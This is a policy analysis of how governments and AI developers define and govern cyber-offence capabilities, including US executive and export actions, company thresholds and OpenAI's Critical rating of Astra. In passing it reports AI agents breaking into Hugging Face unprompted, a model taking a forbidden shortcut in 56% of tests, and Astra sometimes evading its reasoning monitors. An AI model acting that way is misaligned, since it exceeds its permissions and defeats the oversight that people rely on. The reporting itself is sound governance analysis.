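US federal policy went back to defining the risk by capability on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". A model can be covered even if no one has used it to cause harm, and whether or not a human would direct an attack.

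The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore treats covered models both as possible weapons and as tools that defenders should have early.

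The order gives no threshold. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the public release. Testing these versions gives results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to change the model.

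The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. Reviewing the most capable closed models may give the government early warning of new abilities, but no developer can withdraw or monitor an open model if the warning comes after its release.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive details of the White House's AI testing framework, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses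 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

Classifying part of a hacking benchmark makes sense because published tasks can leak into training data and might show attackers which weaknesses worry the government. Those reasons don't explain why the definition of a covered model should also be secret. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

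### Export controls and GPT-5.6

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administration used a different power for this directive than for the order. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the June order, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities in areas including hacking and biology.

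The directive also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export even when the technology stays in the country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off access for all customers to be sure of complying.

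On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or share them with foreign nationals, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Hacking was evidently a major concern, but neither explanation gives a level of ability that triggered the controls or a test that the models later passed.

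On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to reach a wider release, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Tech Policy Press noted that the criteria for choosing the organisations with early access remain unpublished.

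### Is it a licensing system?

The June order says that its provisions on frontier models may not be used to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary and meant to balance American leadership in AI with concerns about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The America First Policy Institute defends the order as formalising what companies already did, such as OpenAI's programme for giving trusted defenders access to a model before the public.

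In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no single step created the system. In Conner's account, the export controls showed every developer what could follow a refusal, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a power to restrict models temporarily, but objects to using such a power in secret, without clear rules from Congress or guaranteed access to the courts.

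A literal licence requirement applied to two models for a little over two weeks. The evidence for a standing system is weaker. It rests mainly on one compelled withdrawal and one delayed launch, both before the framework was finished, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products, and it would have been reckless to treat the government's request as optional. "De facto licence" seems a fair description of what OpenAI faced in June. Whether it describes later releases depends on what happens to a company that declines a review, and there is no such case on the public record yet.

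The legal position is also unsettled. Just Security argued that the administration would need authority from an existing or new statute to impose mandatory licensing lawfully, and that the order claimed none. The export controls used a separate authority, so that argument doesn't settle whether they were lawful.

Companies now have to deal with two federal triggers at once. One is a classified threshold, set by the NSA, for a review that companies can decline. The other is a national security judgement by the Commerce Department, which companies can't decline and which has no published threshold for hacking ability.

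### Britain, China and the international report

Britain relies on cooperation with developers, who agree to let AISI test their models. AISI publishes many of its results, but no company has to delay a release because of a score. When Anthropic disclosed the abilities of an earlier Mythos model in April 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury responded with a joint statement, according to the newsletter techieray. Britain and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also issued an alert in June 2026, but it placed no legal duty on developers. Britain has public measurements and no formal threshold, which is almost the reverse of the American federal approach.

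Because testing is voluntary, a developer can stop cooperating. But AISI can change its tests as models improve, without waiting for Parliament to amend a definition. Companies also have less reason to dispute what a result means, because no penalty follows from it.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, is non-binding guidance from a national cybersecurity standards committee. Since its first version in 2024, the framework has listed cyberattacks among the risks of AI misuse, on the grounds that automation makes attacks easier to carry out and harder to defend against. This resembles the EU's concern with lower barriers to entry. Binding duties come from other sources, including an amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 and includes duties on AI governance, according to techieray.

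The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no legal force either, but many governments use its vocabulary. It classes AI-assisted cyberattacks as misuse, where people "deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. It classes attacks that an agent carries out without instructions as malfunctions. Its third category, "systemic risks", covers the effects of widespread use, such as mass job losses. EU law uses that term differently and counts cyber offence as a systemic risk.

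### The definitions compared

These texts differ most on attacks that a skilled person directs with a model's help. The EU definition and the international report's idea of misuse clearly cover such attacks, but the cyberattack provisions in California and New York do not.

| Text | What triggers it | Numbers | Must a human be absent? | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability, linked to a possible large-scale, sophisticated attack | 10²⁵ operations for the presumption of high-impact capabilities; none for "significantly" | No | Duty to assess and reduce the risk; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
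| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Capability, even with safeguards in place | Tens of billions of parameters; 10²⁶ operations for interim reporting | No | Reports to the federal government |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Capability, on a classified benchmark | Threshold secret; access up to 30 days early | No | None for declining the voluntary review; export controls are a separate power |
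| California SB 53 | Risk of severe harm, combined with the model's conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage; 10²⁶ operations | Yes, for cyberattacks | Published framework and incident reports; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, for cyberattacks | Similar duties plus a disclosure statement; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
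| NIST draft misuse guidance | Capability and the risk it adds to existing tools | None | No | None; voluntary |
| British testing by AISI | No legal trigger; AISI measures capability | None | No | None; voluntary |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Misuse of AI for cyberattacks | None for cyberattacks | No | None directly; other laws impose duties |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Deliberate misuse; unprompted attacks count as malfunctions | None | No | None |

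## What thresholds do AI companies use, and who decides when one is crossed?

European and Californian law leaves developers to set their own capability thresholds for hacking, and the US federal threshold is secret. The most specific public thresholds therefore come from the developers themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra had crossed the higher of the company's two cyber thresholds, and released the model two days later.

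### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, so an attack could meet it and still do far less harm than those OpenAI's thresholds are meant to anticipate.

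OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold could open unprecedented ones.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Either find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish |
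| Against what | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" for the zero-days; "hardened targets" for the attacks |
| Human help | Not specified, beyond the word "automating" | None for the zero-days; only a high-level goal for the attacks |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Apply safeguards during development as well, and halt further development until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection is |

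A model crosses the threshold if it meets any one of the alternatives. The halt rule is less severe than it looks, because the halt ends once OpenAI itself has specified suitable protections. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it built one.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the company can't argue that a model is harmless because a rival's model is just as capable, an argument that EU law may allow. Under another clause, however, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI confirms the facts, announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than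 the competitor.

OpenAI also has a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It copies the Code's definition of cyber offence almost word for word and divides the risk into three tiers. Tier 2 is the High threshold plus a requirement that the model give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the two Critical conditions.

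This has two consequences. First, the EU Code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not reached, so OpenAI would apparently have to add a fourth tier if a model met the Critical conditions. Second, the governance framework has no rule for halting development, only a weaker promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but the promise to stop development is in the other document.

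### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The target doesn't have to be hardened and the model doesn't have to act without a human, so a model that only advises a skilled attacker could qualify. Google must then protect the model's parameters more strongly and, before release, make a written case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company's own governance bodies decide whether that case is good enough.

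Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent. One is the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. If a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model provides significant uplift without enabling the whole outcome, Meta withholds release until it has reduced the risk. These targets are more concrete than OpenAI's because it is possible to check whether a network is patched.

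By contrast, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, records changes to the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, neither of which concerns hacking. Much of the report is an argument about a model acting against its developer's wishes, based on claims such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This kind of argument can include evidence that no single threshold covers, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to identify when the company should have acted.

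Companies revise these documents often, so their wording may change. In all of them, though, the developer writes the threshold and is the first to judge whether a model has reached it.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it sets in advance a score indicating that a model may have reached a threshold. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model.

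The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as testing by human experts. It weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine the finding. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts can take part but have no vote under the framework.

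There are two judgements to make: whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI defines the second even more loosely than the first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the standard for High safeguards, that they sufficiently minimise the risk, "super vague". It argued that anyone would want this at any dangerous level of capability, so the phrase does little to specify what High in particular requires. The second judgement may matter more to the public, because it determines whether a model that has crossed a threshold goes on sale.

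### The Astra decision, step by step

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company would plan for and evaluate each new model as though it could reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles, had nearly tripled in three months. The post defines High differently from the framework, so anyone trying to hold OpenAI to the threshold would first have to choose a definition. Under the post's definition, a model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical, or "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions, which requires no automation.

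In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra at the next level up, Critical. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring every use of it as an agent, and paused any internal work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

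On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and the company concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially limiting its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

OpenAI paused several things that summer, for different reasons:

- After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the break-in.
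- From 7 August, OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of these workloads were still waiting.
- OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It didn't publish the date on which the hold began. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

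The break-in therefore prompted the only pause with a published length. The threshold decision led to a partial stop, and work continued wherever the new controls were in place.

It is debatable whether this satisfied the halt rule, though OpenAI seems to have followed the rule's purpose quite closely and its text less closely. If being unable to rule out Critical counts as reaching it, the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI was still introducing the controls. The company could reply that it had specified them, which is all the rule requires, and that it stopped the work that fell short. But OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On 18 August it was still promising to do so, and two weeks later it judged Astra against conditions written in April 2025.

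### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI used automated benchmarks, including ExploitBench, on which Astra got a perfect score. But OpenAI had reason to distrust these results, because many of the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench were already public and Astra's training data may have included some of them. The strongest support for the rating comes from tests in which OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a real product to attack and waited for results.

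OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of Astra on widely deployed, hardened targets, including a web browser and the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Astra received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research, whereas a human expert usually directs this kind of work and keeps the AI from following dead ends.

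In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an exploit chain, a series of steps that together defeat more than one layer of protection. The chain escaped the isolation that normally confines a web page and ran commands on the computer. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

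In the operating system test, Astra again found several unknown vulnerabilities. Within 12 hours, it had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's two accounts of this result differ slightly. Its post of 1 September says the model combined multiple vulnerabilities, while the system card, published two days later, mentions one vulnerability in the finished exploit. The outcome is the same in both, but chaining several flaws would be somewhat more impressive.

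These results fit the first Critical condition, which concerns zero-day exploits. They are weaker evidence for the second, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. Breaking a browser in a laboratory is one stage of an intrusion, and nobody asked Astra to choose a victim, stay hidden or reach a final objective. OpenAI didn't say which condition it relied on, but its plain-language summary of the finding paraphrases the first, describing the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.

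### What a strict reader would have concluded

The first condition contains at least five terms that OpenAI has not defined, and the rating depends on how one reads them.

| Wording | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" systems | A browser and an operating system, plus other products in further tests | Two successes in expert-led tests are not many |
| "Hardened" | In normal public use, with the usual protections | Every available protection in place |
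| "Critical systems" | Software that important services rely on | The systems that run power grids, banks or hospitals |
| "All severity levels" | Includes the most serious flaws | A demonstrated range, from minor to most serious |
| "Without human intervention" | Nobody guides the research | Nobody steps in after the first instruction |

Astra was clearly Critical on the loose reading, but OpenAI should have rated it High on the strict one. Irregular, an outside security company that tested the model, recorded zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, which is some evidence that the model meets the "many" part of the threshold. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, as OpenAI disclosed. The browser test could also fail the strict version of "without human intervention", because experts noticed the missing protections and sent the model back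 to work. That objection seems weak, because the experts changed the target and contributed nothing to the solution.

A High rating would still have required safeguards against misuse before release, but OpenAI would not have had to protect the model to a Critical standard during development or consider a halt. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which set back its own schedule somewhat. The wording does not require it to read the next borderline case the same way.

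One could go further and argue, on a very loose reading of the framework, that OpenAI had a Critical model before Astra. Its earlier models had already broken into Hugging Face's systems without being told to, which closely resembles the second condition. OpenAI had rated no model before Astra above High. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, a term the framework gives no test for.

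OpenAI could narrow the gap without publishing anything useful to attackers. It could state how many products a model must defeat, require tests to use each product's current public release with its standard protections, and list what supervisors may do during a test. The experts evidently had a standard like this in mind when they rejected the first browser result as incomplete.

### Were the safeguards enough?

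OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving malicious users prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the additional monitoring that customers encounter. Four private companies also tried to bypass the full set of safeguards, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

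OpenAI tested whether its models would attack unprompted by giving them very hard hacking tasks and leaving a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that this monitoring was less dependable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI weighed this against the model's better behaviour and released Astra. That may have been the right decision, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives outsiders no way to check it.

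### Companies grading their own models

The obvious objection is that a company should not decide whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. A finding of Critical delays a release and adds expense, and the people who make the finding depend on the company for their jobs and resources. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is correct, a decision by an outside regulator would not have raised the same doubt.

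Astra is some evidence against the objection, since OpenAI gave its own model the worst rating when a stricter reading would have allowed a lower one. But a Critical rating also advertises how powerful the model is, and OpenAI still released it. The harder test will be whether a company admits that its safeguards are not good enough when that is the case.

Outside testing gives better grounds for confidence. The system card included Irregular's results even though some of them counted against the rating. The British government's testers added independent support in December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised a well-secured simulated network without human help. This evidence bears on the second condition, for which OpenAI had the least evidence of its own. But it came three months after the release, and AISI tested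 the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It therefore supports OpenAI's judgement about what Astra can do, but doesn't settle whether Astra was safe to sell.

Anthropic has invited outsiders to examine its reasoning as well as its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument about misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The argument is only indirectly relevant to cyber offence, because a misaligned model might break into systems unprompted. It rests partly on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That claim may become harder to defend as models get better at hacking.

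The terms of the review also show how much control a company can keep. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had better access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. That threshold does not concern hacking, but the case shows that a well-informed outsider can read the same evidence differently from the developer. No comparable outside review can change a company's decision about a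 cyber threshold.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. For now, each company makes the first decision about whether its model has crossed a threshold, and it usually has the most evidence. AISI and METR can publish a disagreement, and the EU's AI Office can challenge a company's risk assessment under the AI Act.

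## How do rules separate offence from defence and dual-use work?

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Rules about hacking must also consider the user, because finding a flaw is the same act whether the finder intends to fix it or exploit it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, free software that many other programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reported the flaw to FFmpeg's maintainers, who patched it. A criminal using the same model could have found the same flaw.

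Offensive and defensive searches for a flaw diverge only when the finder exploits or reports it, after the model has already helped. Rules meant to apply sooner need another way to tell them apart. Existing texts base the distinction on the tool's design, the user's purpose and permission, the user's identity, or the scale of the possible harm.

### Design: the Wassenaar control on intrusion software

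The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty countries about which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export licence. Each country puts the agreed list into its own law. In 2013, the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list. They were aiming at surveillance software companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

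The agreed definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program follows instructions from outside. The definition does not mention permission or motive, so it covers much of the software used by penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

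The members controlled the platforms that command and deliver intrusion software, and the "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on know-how caused much of the trouble. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the controls in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections under three headings: the definitions covered far more than the drafters intended, the licensing burden would fall on legitimate business, and the control on know-how could cripple security research.

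Symantec and FireEye, which sold security products, complained that the definition covered legitimate software that modifies a system's code to protect it, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The know-how provision would also have covered proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Researchers often send these to software makers, who may not believe a report without one. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product could have needed an export licence to show the company how the flaw worked.

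The United States withdrew its proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, they published three changes:

- They narrowed the wording about platforms to "command and control", to describe malicious tools more precisely.
- They exempted know-how that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure (telling those who can fix a flaw about it) or for responding to a cyber incident.
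- They excluded products that only provide basic software updates and upgrades.

The second change matters most for researchers. Under it, the same technical document can be exempt or controlled depending on why someone sends it, so design alone can't determine whether the rules apply. SecurityWeek still considered the revised wording broad enough to harm research.

The US version followed in October 2021, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) that lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. ACE is unavailable for countries under the strictest US restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba. It also generally excludes government customers in a long list of countries of concern, and private customers in a shorter list of countries, although banks, insurers and hospitals there can still receive most of the controlled items.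 An exporter also can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with information or computers without the owner's authorisation.

The Commerce Department adjusted the ACE licence exception in May 2022, partly by narrowing the favourable treatment of certain government customers in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security expected little disruption. In the product categories that already existed, exporters made 980 shipments in 2020, 120 of them to countries where ACE would not have applied.

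This control is a poor fit for general-purpose AI. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the control applies to items "specially designed or modified" to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. A model that writes exploits because it is good at writing code in general isn't specially designed for any of those purposes. A dedicated hacking product built on the model could fall under the control, but the model would still provide most of the product's capability.

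### Purpose and permission: the Budapest Convention

Criminal liability usually depends on what a person meant to do and whether they had permission. The main international treaty is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature on 23 November 2001 (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2001). Countries that join must create certain offences in their own law.

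Article 6 covers making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a computer program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into systems, intercepting data, or damaging data or computers. The person must act intentionally and "without right", and must intend someone to use the program for one of those crimes. A separate paragraph rules out liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries may opt out of much of the article.

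The word "primarily" is a compromise. If the article covered only tools made exclusively for crime, a seller could avoid liability by pointing to one lawful use. If it had no such limit, it would cover administrators' everyday tools, and liability would depend entirely on proving intent. General-purpose models fall outside the article quite clearly, because nobody designs them primarily to break into computers. The exception for authorised work would cover even a model that a company has adapted for penetration testing.

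Permission is the most useful part of this approach because it distinguishes cases that involve the same commands. Attacking a network is a service if the owner hired the attacker, but a crime if the owner did not consent. OpenAI uses the same test in its rules for security customers, which forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised.

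Rules based on purpose work much better for punishing people than for deciding whether a model should answer them. A court can check whether someone had permission by examining a contract and calling the network's owner as a witness. A model has only the user's word and perhaps a document the user has pasted in, and a criminal can easily lie about having permission.

### Scale, and what the AI Act leaves out

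The EU Code of Practice's definition of cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", so it depends on scale rather than motive. Samwald and colleagues' list of risk sources includes the number of people and businesses using a model, which would be irrelevant if the rule were about one person's intentions. This approach suits a regulator that supervises a few companies, but it gives those companies little help in deciding whether to answer a particular request.

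Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a police force adopts a military hacking system for criminal investigations, that use falls within the Act because it is not exclusively for those purposes. The exclusion also covers only AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duties on systemic risk apply to the models underneath. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public is therefore unlikely to escape those duties just because an army is also a customer.

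The EU AI Act leaves a large gap on hacking, because it does not govern an intelligence agency that builds its own system for breaking into foreign networks. The EU has little choice about this, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

Article 2 has two research exclusions, and both cover systems and models. The first applies to those developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second applies to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. Neither gives security researchers a general exemption. A researcher who uses a commercial model is using a product already on the market, so the model provider's duties stay the same.

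The second exclusion is poorly suited to hacking tests, because a test run inside a laboratory can affect systems outside it, as in the break-ins of summer 2026. The Code's signatories have partly closed this gap by agreeing that they should assess systemic risks during development as well as after release.

### Identity: Glasswing, Trusted Access and Daybreak

Companies can check who their users are, even though they can't know what those users intend. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, because it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Instead it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.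 Participants could use the model to search for flaws in their own and open-source software and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose code many others rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

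In December 2025, OpenAI promised a scheme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the original version, which kept bans on data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing, and offered $10 million in credits to defensive teams. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Anthropic reorganised its vetting into three levels in October 2026 and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest.

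| Level | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
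| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised security models, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra |

To get Daybreak Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for government identification and sometimes a live photograph. The higher levels require much more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets an established testing firm qualify through a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within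 two weeks, but high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

Some restrictions remain after approval. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at all three levels. OpenAI forbids customers from passing their access to others.

Vetting depends on facts that a company may not be able to check quickly. During the export controls of June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. A verified customer can also turn dishonest or lose control of an account. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

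### What the public models block

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and outputs. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

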